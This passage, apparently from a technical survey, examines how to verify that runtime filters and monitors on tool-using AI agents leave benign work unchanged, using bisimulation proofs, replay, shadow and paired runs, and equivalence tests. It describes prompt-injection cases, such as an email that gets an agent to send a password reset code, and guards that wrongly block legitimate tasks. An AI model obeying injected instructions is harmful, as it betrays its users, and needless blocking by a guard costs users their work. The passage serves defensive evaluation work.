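The only difficult part of the proof is showing that the three assumptions hold. They concern the filter and its connections to the host, which are usually far smaller than the model and much easier to analyse.

If the filter uses a classifier to judge whether actions comply with the policy, the first assumption to fail is that benign actions pass, because the classifier will sometimes block one. After a false block, the filtered agent's context contains a denial that the unfiltered agent never received. The pair is then no longer in $R$, so the proof does not cover any later steps.

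With an exact rule such as the spending cap, the assumption about private memory is probably the first to fail. The check takes time, and tools can read the clock. A login may expire during the delay, or a colleague may move the invoice. The filter might also use up a request quota that it shares with the agent's tools, or write its log into a folder that the agent later lists. A filter that adds warnings to suspicious tool responses, as Claude Code's does, breaks the assumption about responses whenever it adds a warning to a harmless one.

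### Network monitors that leave correct programs alone

In *NEST*, Larsen, Scalas and colleagues (2026) prove a theorem of nearly this form for computer networks. They generate monitors that run on network switches and drop any message that breaks an agreed protocol. One test case is an online bookshop. Its information server asks one machine for a book's reviews and another for its details, waits for the reviews, then for the details, and then answers the customer.

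Networks can deliver messages out of order. If the details arrive before the reviews, a monitor that followed the protocol strictly would drop a valid message. The monitor can't store the message until the reviews arrive, because switches have little memory. Larsen and colleagues therefore let the monitor accept an early message if the server could still use it later. The monitor then removes every branch of the protocol in which the server could not use that message.

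They prove that the network $N$ with a monitor at every machine is bisimilar to $N$ without monitors, matching each step in which a message is delivered or a program takes a message from its queue. They call this result soundness, a term that in runtime verification can mean the absence of false alarms. In enforcement theory, the result is called transparency. Their model doesn't treat the monitor's check as a separate step, so they can match steps one to one and don't need weak bisimulation.

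The theorem has two conditions. Any two machines must take turns sending to each other, and every message a program sends must eventually be used by its recipient (assuming no machine waits forever when it could act). To see why the second condition matters, suppose a shop's server expects either an order from the customer followed by an invoice from the warehouse, or a cancellation followed by a refund note. If the invoice arrives first, the monitor accepts it and then rejects any cancellation. If the customer then cancels, the monitor drops a message that the customer's protocol allowed. Without the monitor, the server would have accepted the cancellation and then got stuck waiting for a refund note, with an unusable invoice in its queue. The theorem excludes this case because the fault lies in the combination of protocols.

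The theorem also assumes a perfect network. Larsen and colleagues tested ten protocols in simulation, and on a reliable network the monitors rejected no packets from correct programs. They then made the network lose 1% of packets, duplicate 1%, and delay others by up to 100 milliseconds. Under these conditions, the paper's table lists rejections for six of the ten protocols, from 3 packets in the bookshop to 315 in an auction, although its text reports none. The monitors drop packets that arrive out of order and wait for the sender to resend them. In all ten protocols the monitors accepted as many packets as on the reliable network, so the messages evidently got through. The rejections would therefore make no difference to someone who watches only the messages, but they might show up in packet counts or delays.

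Like transparency in general, the theorem does not limit what a monitor does after a program breaks the protocol. In the bookshop test with a faulty program, one version of the monitor dropped 100 bad packets and let the other 800 through. Another version closed each session at the first bad packet, and only 100 packets got through in total.

### Proofs that compare a system with its specification

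Many bisimulation proofs about filters compare an implementation with a specification, rather than a filtered system with an unfiltered one, so they don't directly address whether the filter leaves benign behaviour unchanged.

In *When Can Agents Safely Checkpoint, Fork, Restore, and Merge?*, Zheng, Song and colleagues (2026) study agent runtimes, the host software that runs agents and their tools. Some runtimes let an agent save its progress, return to a saved point, or split its work into branches. In their example, an agent buying a laptop for a school saves its progress, gets the purchase approved and authorises a payment to one supplier. It then returns to the saved point to consider another supplier. The restored workspace has no record of the payment, so a poorly designed runtime might let the agent pay both.

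Their runtime keeps a record that the agent can't edit, and checks every tool call against it. They prove a weak bisimulation between this runtime and an ideal machine that makes each change in a single, indivisible step. The visible events include answers to the agent, requests sent to tools, and returned values. Internal computation and recovery after a crash are hidden, and so is endless internal activity. The proof leaves the agent's reasoning unrestricted, so like the argument for the office assistant it holds for any model. (The authors checked the finite core of the system in Lean, but the bisimulation itself is a written proof.)

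The ideal machine refuses the same calls as the runtime, however, so the theorem holds even if their shared rules block legitimate work. Zheng and colleagues give an example. A software team has a normal plan, to get approval and then deploy, and an emergency plan, to deploy and then file a report. The policy allows both sequences, but an agent can't safely keep both plans open. Once it has deployed, the normal plan can finish only in the forbidden order, and if the runtime prevents it from deploying first, the emergency plan is impossible. The runtime therefore rejects the combined workflow, even though it contains two compliant runs. Zheng and colleagues do prove that their checker allows the largest safe set of runs whenever one exists, so it is no stricter than its safety condition requires. This guarantee is useful, but it is weaker than leaving every compliant run unchanged.

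Another example is Copilot, a language for writing monitors that NASA uses on experimental aircraft. Its compiler translates a short description of a monitor into a C program. *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (Scott, Perez and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that proves, for each monitor, that the C program behaves as the description requires.

Their running example is a thermostat that averages the last five temperature readings. It signals for the heating to go on below 18 degrees and off above 21. In the description, the readings form an endless stream $s$. The C program keeps only five of them in an array `buf`, overwrites the oldest each time, and uses a counter `idx` to remember where the oldest is. At time $n$, the two states correspond if

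$$s(n + i) = \texttt{buf}[(\texttt{idx} + i) \bmod 5] \qquad \text{for } i = 0, \ldots, 4.$$

The tool shows that this equation holds at the start, that one time step preserves it, and that both versions send the same signals. For the time step, it uses symbols in place of actual temperatures, so a single proof covers all possible readings. An automatic solver then proves the resulting claims, five for the start and 44 for the step. The bisimulation is strong because one tick of the description corresponds to exactly one call to the C program's `step` function.

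The tool found real errors in the compiler. For example, the C version of a function that returns the sign of a number gave 1 for zero, where the description required 0.

Scott and colleagues distinguish verifying a monitor, which means showing that the code matches the description, from validating it, which means showing that the description captures what people intended. Their bisimulation proof only verifies the monitor. If someone types 28 degrees instead of 18 in the description, the proof still succeeds and the heating stays on too long. The proof also doesn't establish transparency, because it doesn't compare the monitored system with an unmonitored one, but it could support a proof that does. The argument for the office assistant assumes that the filter passes every benign action, and a developer would probably establish this from a readable description of the rules. Proving that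 the running code matches that description rules out a compiler error that would make the assumption false.

### A security proof that cannot detect lost usefulness

The choice of what to compare matters even more in security proofs. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) presents PlanTERS, a framework for agents that follow a fixed plan. A trusted planner writes the plan from the user's request before the agent reads any untrusted content. A prompt injection could later lead the model to make a call that isn't in the plan.

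PlanTERS compares this agent with a reference agent that has the same plan and the same runtime filter, but whose model never obeys untrusted content. Say that a system leaks the pair of secrets $(\sigma_1, \sigma_2)$ if it has two runs, one with each secret, in which the attacker does the same things but observes something different. The agent is relatively secure if

$$\text{agent leaks } (\sigma_1, \sigma_2) \;\Rightarrow\; \text{reference leaks } (\sigma_1, \sigma_2)$$

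for every pair of secrets, with both systems starting from the same memory. An injection may therefore reveal only what the task could have revealed anyway.

This definition allows intended disclosures without requiring a developer to list them separately for each task. Suppose a user lets an agent send her calendar to anyone who asks for a meeting. An attacker who hides the instruction "send your calendar" in an email gains nothing, because an ordinary meeting request would have got the same reply. If the email also gets the agent to send a password reset code, the agent is insecure, because the reference never sends the code to anyone.

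The main defence in PlanTERS is a fence, which means that the filter withdraws every tool an injected instruction could call when the agent first reads untrusted content. Using the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL, Dongol proves that a fence makes every plan relatively secure against an attacker who sees the contents and order of messages but not their timing. The proof requires that each injection is a single call and that the filter never gives the tools back. In the proof, the filter silently denies each injected call while the reference agent waits, much as the unfiltered assistant does during a check. Both agents then continue from matching states.

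Suppose the office assistant has a fixed plan to read the inbox, pay the invoice and email the receipt. The inbox is untrusted, so the fence withdraws `transfer` and `send_email` as soon as the assistant has read it, and the supplier never gets paid. The agent is still relatively secure, because the reference agent has the same filter and can't pay the supplier either. Dongol acknowledges this limitation. A filter that denies every call is trivially secure by this definition, so developers have to check separately that the agent can complete its task.

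A fence doesn't always change benign behaviour. Another of Dongol's agents only summarises an email for its user, and the fence withdraws its ability to fetch web pages. The plan never fetches one, so the summary is the same as before. The missing check is therefore to compare the reference agent with and without the filter, as the proof for the office assistant does. For a fixed plan and a fence, this means checking whether the plan uses a withdrawn tool after the first untrusted read. The summary plan passes, but the invoice plan fails because it uses `transfer`.

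The two kinds of proof also make different assumptions about the model. In PlanTERS, the attacker chooses which content the model will treat as instructions and fixes in advance the steps at which the model will obey. Real agents read their denials and may react to them, but the theorems don't cover a model that decides whether to obey after seeing the filter's response. The bisimulation argument doesn't need this restriction because, under its assumptions, the filter denies nothing in a benign run. It also applies to agents that choose each call as they go, which PlanTERS doesn't cover because without a fixed plan there is no reference agent.

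## Comparing runs with and without the filter

A filter that uses a classifier will sometimes block a benign action, so the bisimulation proof no longer applies and developers have to test the filter on actual runs. They can feed it recorded runs (replay), run it on live traffic without letting it intervene (shadow operation), or run the same task from the same starting state once with the filter and once without (paired runs). Paired runs require the most resources, but they are the only method that lets the filter affect what the agent does next.

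### Replay over recorded runs

In a replay, the tester feeds recorded benign traces to the filter one action at a time and notes each verdict. No agent is running, so if the filter would have blocked the second action, the tester still continues to the third. The result is a list of recorded actions that the filter would have blocked.

In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues replayed runs from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do banking, email, travel and messaging tasks with simulated tools. Their monitor had five general rules, such as requiring approval before an agent moves money. At least one rule fired on 36 of 123 benign runs by the model GPT-4o, the 29.3% mentioned earlier. In banking the share was 79.2%. These figures only approximate how often blocking would make benign tasks fail, because nobody reran the tasks with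 blocking on.

Much of this results from what the recordings contain. In AgentDojo the user writes only one message, at the start, so the traces contain no approvals and the payment rule fires on every payment. In τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark where users do reply, 52.5% of 1,980 recorded runs contain the user's permission before the agent changes anything. A replay is therefore informative only if the traces contain the facts the filter would have in live use. Kekatos and colleagues propose recording twelve fields for every event, including the time, the recipient, any approval, and the state before and after.

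Translating the traces for the filter can also introduce errors. The program that prepared the AgentDojo traces classified tools by matching words in their names. It matched "ack" as an approval, so it misclassified unrelated Slack tools. Fixing this and a similar error lowered the benign firing rate from 31.7% to 29.3%. Four ways of classifying the tools gave rates between 26.0% and 43.9% with the same rules and runs.

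Replay works best for comparing two versions of a filter, because both get identical input. It would be hard to isolate the effect of one rule as cleanly in a live experiment. When Kekatos and colleagues narrowed the payment rule to recipients who had not appeared in the user's account records, the alarm disappeared in 75 of 700 benign banking runs. Replay verdicts also carry over to live use if they depend only on the filter's inputs. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) describes such a checker, which makes the same decision about each call on a finished trace as it would online. The spending cap's verdicts carry over too. A classifier hosted by another company may give different verdicts in live use, since the company can update it between the replay and the deployment.

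After the first action that the filter would have blocked, the rest of the trace comes from an agent that was not blocked. The filter's later verdicts may therefore concern actions that a blocked agent would never propose. For this reason, Liu (2026), in *From Tool Connection to Execution Control*, stops each replay at the first decision that differs from the recorded one. Liu runs the single call that the decision applies to on a copy of the recorded state, and doesn't guess how the model would have continued.

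Plain replay also can't detect a filter that corrupts a tool's response or breaks a connection, because no tools run. Toyoda and colleagues instead fed a fixed list of actions through real agent software, with no model involved, so every run executed the same actions. They did this to measure which actions a filter checks, but running the same list with and without the filter would also show whether the host still carries out each action the same way.

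### Shadow operation

In shadow operation, the filter checks live agents' actions and logs its verdicts but blocks nothing. *Mind the GAP* (2026) calls this mode "Observe". The model gets the same system prompt, tool descriptions and tool responses as it would without the filter. The result is again a list of actions the filter would have blocked, but these come from current work, including tasks that nobody thought to put in a benchmark.

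*Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) describes a monitor on a production agent that looked for signs of fabricated text, such as repeated boilerplate. On its first shadow run, it fired on a star-rating field that about ten sources legitimately shared. If the monitor had been enforcing its verdicts, this would have happened every day. The developers changed the rule the same day, and the monitor then did not fire for 26 days. The lack of alarms alone could also mean that the monitor had stopped detecting anything, but in an offline test repeated after the change, it still caught all six bad cases and flagged none of the four good ones.

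Companies often make shadow operation a stage of deployment. In *Persona Guardrail* (2026), a new policy must pass tests on clear-cut cases, attacks and a sample of live traffic, then run in shadow on sampled traffic before it can block anything. *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (2026) describes a gateway where switching on a new usage limit directly can block people at once, because the limit counts what they have already used. The spending cap would do the same if someone enabled it at noon and it counted the morning's payments.

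A person has to read the log and decide which verdicts were wrong, since live traffic comes without labels. The log can also differ from what an enforcing filter would do. Suppose the supplier has received 350 and the assistant proposes paying another 200. The shadow filter logs a block, but the payment goes through and the total becomes 550. If the assistant then proposes paying 100, the shadow filter logs a second block. An enforcing filter would have stopped the 200, kept the total at 350 and allowed the 100.

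Some filters leave no blocked calls to log. *SafeMCP* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) presents a filter that removes risky tools from the list before the agent chooses one. The agent can't propose a tool it never sees, so a wrongly removed tool produces no blocked call. A tester could check whether benign runs without the filter used any tool it would have removed, but a shorter list might also change how the agent chooses among the remaining tools. Detecting that change requires paired runs with and without the filter.

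### Paired runs from a reset environment

For a paired run, the tester needs a task, a saved starting state, and the same model and settings for both runs. The tester restores the starting state and runs the task without the filter, then restores the state again and runs the task with the filter. This produces two complete traces and two final states.

The reset has to include the filter's memory. If a tester restores the mailbox and the bank ledger but forgets the filter's counters, the third filtered run of the invoice task takes the supplier's total to 600, and the filter blocks a benign payment. The reset also has to include the clock, because an invoice due today in one run may be overdue in the next.

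Mayoral-Vilches (2026), in *CTO*, replayed the recorded tool calls from 384 AgentDojo runs, some with guards and some without, in fresh copies of the environments. Every replay had the same outcome as its original run. The simulated tools therefore added no variation, so any difference between two runs of a task had to come from the guard or the model.

The main difficulty is that the model may act differently on two runs even without a filter. Paired runs also cover only tasks that someone has built an environment for.

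### Matching two runs of the invoice task

Suppose a paired run of the invoice task produces these traces:

| | Without the filter | With the filter |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 09:00:02 `read_inbox()` | 09:00:02 `read_inbox()` |
| 2 | 09:00:06 `transfer(supplier, 200)`; the bank returns TX-4471 | 09:00:09 `transfer(supplier, 200.00)`; the bank returns TX-9023 |
| 3 | 09:00:10 `send_email(supplier, "Here is the receipt for TX-4471.")` | 09:00:15 `send_email(supplier, "Receipt attached, ref. TX-9023.")` |
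| 4 | | 09:00:19 `send_email(supplier, "Receipt attached, ref. TX-9023.")` |

A literal comparison would find a difference in almost every line, and most of these differences are irrelevant.

To normalise the two runs, the tester sets the clock times aside for a separate comparison and replaces both bank references with the same label, say `ref-1`, wherever they occur. If the filtered assistant had quoted a number that the bank never issued, consistent relabelling would preserve the error, whereas deleting the references would hide it. Normalisation does not work for every state. In Liu's replay, clock values made it impossible to verify the recorded state for 86 allowed calls, and Liu did not count these as matches.

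The tester aligns the tool calls from the two runs by matching calls to the same tool in order, allowing gaps. This gives three pairs and one extra email. Comparing line by line would also work here, but if the extra call had come first, every later line would look different.

Two arguments can be written differently but have the same value, as with the amounts 200 and 200.00. Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026) had to correct their scoring in *Jev-Guard* because it was ambiguous about "42,000" and "42000". They applied the correction to every condition and rescored the saved runs. Looser matching is dangerous for other fields, however. Liu found that ignoring capital letters can make two different recipients look the same. The tester should therefore choose a matching rule for each field before looking at the results.

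The emails are also worded differently, which is harmless here because the supplier gets the receipt and the right reference either way. The difference would matter if one email mentioned a payment of 2,000. A tester can tell these cases apart by listing the facts the reader needs and checking each email for them. Mayoral-Vilches scored one test this way, counting an answer as complete only if it contained all three facts the user had requested.

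**Comparing final states can miss effects outside the test environment.** In both runs, the supplier has received 200 and the inbox is unchanged. If the environment stores only the ledger and the inbox, the final states are equal, even though the supplier got two emails in the filtered run. Perhaps the filter's check on the first email's response timed out, so the assistant saw an error and tried again. Liu's scripted tests avoid this problem by logging the target and full content of every write and delivery, so a second delivery remains visible.

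### Results from AgentDojo

Liu studied agents that connect to their tools in the style of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for such connections. Two filters, an access list at a gateway and a runtime called HCP, enforced the same rule. The rule let agents read anything but write only what AgentDojo's sample solution writes.

On 24 tasks without attacks, the model GPT-6.1 Sol completed 19 without a filter, 16 with the access list and 17 with HCP. Of the 19 tasks completed without a filter, three failed with the access list and two failed with HCP, and neither filter led to success on a task that had failed without one. Results with the two filters also differed on three tasks, as the model completed two of them only with HCP and one only with the access list. Both filters had applied the rule correctly to every call, so this difference probably came from the model's own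 variation. That variation affected as many tasks as the access list appeared to, and 24 tasks are too few to distinguish a filter's effect from it.

A follow-up with three other models and 24 new tasks had a similar result. Agents completed 68 of 69 scored runs without a filter, 60 of 68 with the access list and 59 of 67 with HCP. These totals exclude three unfiltered and nine filtered runs that reached a limit on turns or tool calls. If blocked agents tend to retry until they reach the limit, excluding these runs makes the filters look better than they are.

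Liu then examined all the filtered runs from both studies offline, including those with attacks. They contained 3,299 calls, and the filters had denied 241 writes. Liu compared each denied write with the calls in the sample solution:

| Class | Meaning | Denied writes |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalent | Every differing field demonstrably makes no difference to the effect | 1 |
| Substantive difference | Every sample call to the same tool differs in something that matters, such as the date | 219 |
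| Unresolved | The sample solution uses the tool, but the comparison settles nothing | 6 |
| No reference | The sample solution never uses the tool | 15 |

The one equivalent call differed in a field that the tool never reads. Accepting other date formats, city names or capitalisation would not have allowed any of the 241 writes, so trivial formatting differences did not cause the blocks.

A call can differ substantively from the sample solution and still be legitimate, because the sample is only one way to do the task. In the first study, the filters denied 40 calls that were not aimed at an attacker's goal. Most of them differed from the sample in a date or time, a channel name or a title, and a user might well accept a meeting with another title. These denials, like those under the read-only policy that Sankar and colleagues tested, were correct under the rule as written, but some of them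 probably stopped legitimate work.

The filters that Mayoral-Vilches tested interfered with benign tasks, as classifiers often do. A small model specialised in security completed 23 of 32 benign AgentDojo tasks without a guard. It completed 13 with a fast guard that scores each case in a single step, and 22 with a slower one that generates a written verdict. The fast guard was also slightly worse at stopping attacks, which succeeded in 4 of 64 runs, compared with 2 with the slower guard and 16 without a guard.

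Gains and losses on individual tasks could cancel out in the total of 22, as in any success rate, so a tester should compare the outcomes task by task, as Liu did.

Hu and colleagues compared Jev-Guard, their guard, with a language model acting as judge on 64 normal AgentDojo tasks. Agents completed 51 tasks with Jev-Guard and 57 with the judge. Jev-Guard blocked 25 actions across ten tasks, and the judge blocked three actions across three tasks. Hu and colleagues do not call the 25 blocks false, because they had no labels for individual actions and an agent can make a mistake during a normal task.

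One of these stops was almost certainly unhelpful. In a banking task, the agent tried to check a balance, and Jev-Guard scored "allow" at 0.48, "block" at 0.28 and "ask" at 0.24. "Allow" scored highest but was below the fixed threshold of 0.55, so the guard switched to "ask", which ends the action in an automated run. This cause was visible in the log of verdicts, but could not have been found from a completion rate.

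A filter can also appear to improve benign work. On 24 authorised requests that Hu and colleagues wrote, agents completed 20 without a guard and 22 with Jev-Guard and a set of fixed rules. The extra successes may be chance, but anyone who claims that behaviour is unchanged has to explain them as well as the losses.

### What false-block and completion rates miss

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents*, report three measures for 300 safe household tasks in a simulator. The false-positive rate is the share of safe instructions that the guard intercepts, and the completion rate is the share of tasks that the agent finishes. The latency ratio divides the average time per task with the guard by the time without it. With GPT-4o as the planner, the results for two of the guards were:

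| Guard | False positives | Tasks completed | Latency ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 64.77% | 1.00 |
| AgentSpec | 3.36% | 63.76% | 1.03 |
| RoboSafe | 91.00% | 11.33% | 4.45 |

According to the paper's introduction to guardrails, agents handle benign instructions "exactly as if no guardrail were present". RoboSafe plainly refutes this claim. AgentSpec comes much closer to supporting it, but its figures don't establish it.

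The share of tasks a filter intercepts and the share the agent completes can't be worked out from each other. AgentSpec intercepted more than 3% of the tasks, but completion fell by only one percentage point. The agent failed about a third of the tasks even without a filter, and blocking a task that would have failed anyway doesn't lower the completion rate. RoboSafe left only 9% of the tasks alone, but the agent completed 11%, so some tasks must have succeeded after an intervention, probably because RoboSafe can suggest a corrected action.

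The latency ratio has a similar flaw, because a task that a guard blocks ends early and lowers the average. This can make a guard appear to speed up the agent, as with one that scored 0.96.

A false-block rate is good at finding direct interference, and it can identify the rule responsible. It doesn't reveal what the agent did afterwards, or any effect that isn't a block, such as a missing tool or an added warning. It also covers only the inputs that the tester chose to call benign. In another test by Mayoral-Vilches, the fast guard flagged none of 70 harmless documents. A further 165 documents held the facts that the user had asked for along with an injected instruction. An ordinary small model ignored every one of these instructions and completed all 165 tasks. With the guard it completed 144, because the guard refused 21 documents outright. The guard had prevented nothing and cost 21 tasks,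 with a false-block rate of zero on the harmless set. (If the policy forbids using any document that contains an injection, the refusals were correct, but the user still lost the answers.)

Task completion shows losses like these, whatever their cause, if they make the task fail. It doesn't show changes within a successful run. In the invoice example, the supplier received the email twice, but both rates would be perfect because the filter blocked nothing and the assistant paid the supplier and sent the receipt.

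## Telling a filter's effect from ordinary variation

If someone runs the invoice task twice without a filter, the assistant may search the inbox with different words, or succeed once and fail once. Comparing a filtered run with an unfiltered one will show the same kinds of difference, even if the filter caused none of them. A tester therefore has to measure how much unfiltered runs differ from each other, and use a statistical method that can support a claim of no important change, which an ordinary significance test can't do.

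### Where the variation comes from

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It computes a probability for every possible next token, and a program called the decoder picks one using pseudo-random numbers. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) explains how an agent amplifies small differences. One changed token can lead to a different tool call, whose response changes the context for every later step. Fixing the seed, the starting value for the pseudo-random numbers, reproduces the token choices only if the model, the context and the numerical conditions are also the same.

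The numerical conditions are hard to hold fixed. Computers round, so $(a+b)+c$ can differ slightly from $a+(b+c)$. Providers process several users' requests in one batch, and the batch size can change the order of the additions. According to *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025), this is the most common source of numerical noise, and outputs can differ even with a fixed seed and at temperature 0, where the decoder always picks the most probable token. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured the noise when the decoder does sample. The noise hardly affected tokens with a probability near 0 or 1, but it mattered for those between 0.2 and 0.8, where the model could easily have picked another token. Special low-level routines can make outputs identical down to the last bit, but they have drawbacks, as *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) notes.

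Ray's experiments show how much results can vary between repeated runs, even at temperature 0. In 389 unfiltered runs with attacks hidden in the tools' responses, 45 attacks succeeded. When Ray ran the same 389 cases again, 38 succeeded. A tester who had added a filter that had no effect before the second round might have credited it with stopping seven attacks.

Tools also add variation, because a web page or a database can change between runs. Snapshots and recorded responses prevent this, but fixing the random seed does not. Even with everything held fixed, a single seed produces only one of many possible runs, so it is usually better to measure the variation than to try to remove it.

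### Comparing unfiltered runs with each other

*How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) ran six models ten times on each of 19 tasks, such as looking up contacts and scheduling meetings, for a total of 1,140 traces. The simulated tools always gave the same response to the same call, so the variation came from the models and the servers that ran them.

The first of Yagubyan's two main scores, tool sequence similarity, compares the names of the tools in two runs, in order. If these sequences are $s$ and $s'$, the score is

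$$1 - \frac{\text{EditDist}(s, s')}{\max(|s|, |s'|)},$$

where the edit distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one sequence into the other. In the paired run of the invoice task, the filtered assistant sent the email twice. The edit distance is 1 and the longer trace has four calls, so the similarity is 0.75.

Argument consistency compares the calls at the same position in two runs. If $f$ and $f'$ are the sets of argument names and values in the two calls, the score is

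$$\frac{|f \cap f'|}{|f \cup f'|}.$$

Compared literally, `transfer(supplier, 200)` and `transfer(supplier, 200.00)` share only the recipient, which is one of three distinct name–value pairs, so they score 0.33.

Across pairs of runs, consistency averaged 0.87 for tool sequences and 0.69 for arguments. Arguments scored lower partly because two calls to different tools get 0 for their arguments. The final messages matched word for word in fewer than 5% of cases. Argument consistency was 0.72 for clearly specified requests and 0.52 for ambiguous ones. Because consistency depends on the task and the models date from 2024 and 2025, developers should measure ordinary variation between runs on their own tasks with their current model.

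How a tester should read a paired result depends on how much unfiltered runs vary among themselves. Suppose filtered and unfiltered runs have a tool sequence similarity of 0.87. If unfiltered runs differ from each other just as much, the score is no evidence that the filter had any effect.

Yagubyan found no significant correlation between argument consistency and success ($r = 0.12$, $p = 0.31$), and therefore calls the variation in arguments benign. That conclusion is too strong, because the result is compatible with a modest correlation. Some differences in arguments would also be harmful, such as a payment to the wrong supplier.

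### Why "no significant difference" is not equivalence

People who test filters can easily make the same mistake. An ordinary significance test assumes that the filter has no effect and checks whether the data contradict that assumption. With few runs, they rarely will, even if the assumption is false.

McNemar's test, the standard test for paired yes-or-no outcomes, uses only the pairs in which one run succeeded and the other failed. If the filter has no effect, each of these pairs is equally likely to be a loss or a gain. Three losses and no gains, as with the access list in Liu's 24 tasks, give $p = 2 \times (1/2)^3 = 0.25$. This isn't significant, but the estimated drop in success rate is 12.5 percentage points.

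*Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) examined 16 claims that a compressed model performs as well as the original. None stated in advance how large a difference would still count as equivalent. The paper also examined 145 comparisons in which both models had exactly the same accuracy. In 128 of them, the two models got different questions right, but the gains and losses cancelled out.

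### Two one-sided tests

To show equivalence, the tester reverses the burden of proof. Let $\Delta$ be the success rate with the filter minus the rate without it, and let $m$ be the equivalence margin, the largest difference that will still count as unchanged. The tester then tries to reject two hypotheses, that the filter does at least $m$ of harm and that it brings at least $m$ of improvement:

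$$H_{1}: \Delta \le -m \qquad\qquad H_{2}: \Delta \ge +m.$$

With an estimate $\hat\Delta$ and its standard error $SE$, the tester rejects both at the 5% level if

$$\frac{\hat\Delta + m}{SE} > 1.645 \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{\hat\Delta - m}{SE} < -1.645.$$

This is the same as checking that the 90% confidence interval for $\Delta$ lies entirely between $-m$ and $+m$. Running two tests doesn't double the risk of error. If the filter truly lowers success by $m$ or more, a false claim of equivalence requires rejecting $H_1$, which happens at most 5% of the time. Having to reject $H_2$ as well can't make a false claim more likely, as *Using Large Language Models as Low-Cost Statistical Estimators for Human-Response Data* (2026) explains.

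The tester has to choose the margin before seeing the data and justify the choice. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) uses 5 percentage points to compare its best models, because the next group of models was 30 to 48 points behind. For a filter, the margin should depend on how many extra failures users would accept. Someone who uses the agent to pay 100 invoices a week might accept one extra failure but not five.

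A margin calculated from the results proves much less than one set in advance. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) reports the smallest margin at which each result would have passed, but only as a bound on the effect. For one replication, the bound was 0.427 standard deviations, so wide that the paper calls the result inconclusive.

### How many runs the test needs

Suppose that the agent succeeds at 80% of tasks, the margin is 5 points, and the filter in fact changes nothing. The tester wants at most a 5% chance of wrongly declaring equivalence and a 90% chance of correctly declaring it. With separate, independent runs for each version, the number needed per version is

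$$n = \frac{(z_{1-\alpha} + z_{1-\beta/2})^2 \cdot 2p(1-p)}{m^2} = \frac{(1.645 + 1.645)^2 \times 0.32}{0.05^2} \approx 1{,}385.$$

Here $p$ is the success rate, $\alpha = 0.05$ and $\beta = 0.10$ are the two error rates, and $z_q$ is the value below which a standard normal variable falls with probability $q$. With paired runs, the share of pairs that disagree, $p_d$, replaces $2p(1-p)$. If 10% of pairs disagree,

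$$n_{\text{pairs}} = \frac{(1.645 + 1.645)^2 \times 0.10}{0.05^2} \approx 433.$$

The formulas halve $\beta$ because chance can push the estimate too far in either direction. Singh's version uses $z_{1-\beta}$ instead, which gives sample sizes that are too small when the true difference is zero. An experiment planned with it for 80% power then has only about a 60% chance of passing.

Pairing saves runs only if tasks differ in difficulty. If the agent always succeeds on 70% of tasks, always fails on 10%, and has an even chance on the remaining 20%, its success rate is 80%, and two unfiltered runs of the same task will have different outcomes 10% of the time. If it instead had an 80% chance on every task, the outcomes would differ 32% of the time, and the tester would need 1,385 pairs. The tester can therefore use unfiltered runs to get a planning value for $p_d$ before doing any filtered ones.

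Tightening the margin from 5 points to 1 means the test needs 25 times as many runs, or about 10,800 pairs. The test also needs more runs if the filter does a little harm. If the true loss is 2 points and the margin is 5, the gap between them is only 3 points, and the requirement rises from 433 pairs to about 950.

### Reading a paired result

Suppose that the tester runs 433 pairs and counts $b$ tasks that succeeded only without the filter and $c$ that succeeded only with it. Then

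$$\hat\Delta = \frac{c - b}{n}, \qquad SE = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\,b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}\,}.$$

These four invented results all have the same margin of 5 points:

| Lost | Gained | Change in points | 90% interval | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 19 | −1.2 | −3.6 to 1.3 | Equivalent |
| 12 | 2 | −2.3 | −3.7 to −0.9 | Equivalent, with a small loss |
| 30 | 13 | −3.9 | −6.4 to −1.5 | Inconclusive |
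| 50 | 5 | −10.4 | −13.1 to −7.7 | Changed |

With 12 losses and 2 gains, the difference is significant under McNemar's test but falls within the margin. With 30 losses and 13 gains, the filter almost certainly does some harm, but the tester needs more runs to learn whether the harm exceeds the margin.

*AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) also recommends three verdicts (pass, fail and inconclusive) for testing whether a new version of an agent is worse. If 45 of 50 runs succeed, for example, the true success rate could still be below a required 85%, so the verdict is inconclusive. If 180 of 200 succeed, the agent passes.

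Bhardwaj's rule for comparing two versions is less suitable for filters. It passes the new version if the difference isn't significant and the test had enough power to detect a harmful difference. If a filter causes a real but trivial loss of 1 point, the loss will become significant with enough runs, so the filter can't pass. But the loss is also too small to count as a failure, so the verdict stays inconclusive however much more data the tester collects. Checking the interval against the margin avoids this problem.

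### Repeated tasks and early stopping

The sample sizes assume that every pair is independent. If the tester gets 433 pairs by running 40 tasks about 11 times each, a filter that always breaks one task will produce 11 losses together. For $k$ pairs per task, whose differences have correlation $\rho$ within a task, the number of pairs has to grow by a factor of

$$1 + (k-1)\rho.$$

With $k = 11$ and $\rho = 0.1$, the factor is 2, so the tester needs about 866 pairs. Each extra repetition helps less as $k$ grows, so adding tasks is usually better.

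A simple way to handle clustering is to average the differences within each task and then test the averages. *The Organization of Inference* (2026) did this for 40 tasks with an equivalence margin of 10 points. One estimated difference was −10.00 points, at the margin, and the equivalence test gave $p = 0.500$. The paper concludes that this result did not show equivalence.

Ray applies McNemar's test to 389 combinations of a user task and an attack goal, treating each as one pair. The combinations come from only 57 user tasks, each matched with five to nine goals. If results for the same user task resemble each other, counting every combination separately overstates the evidence.

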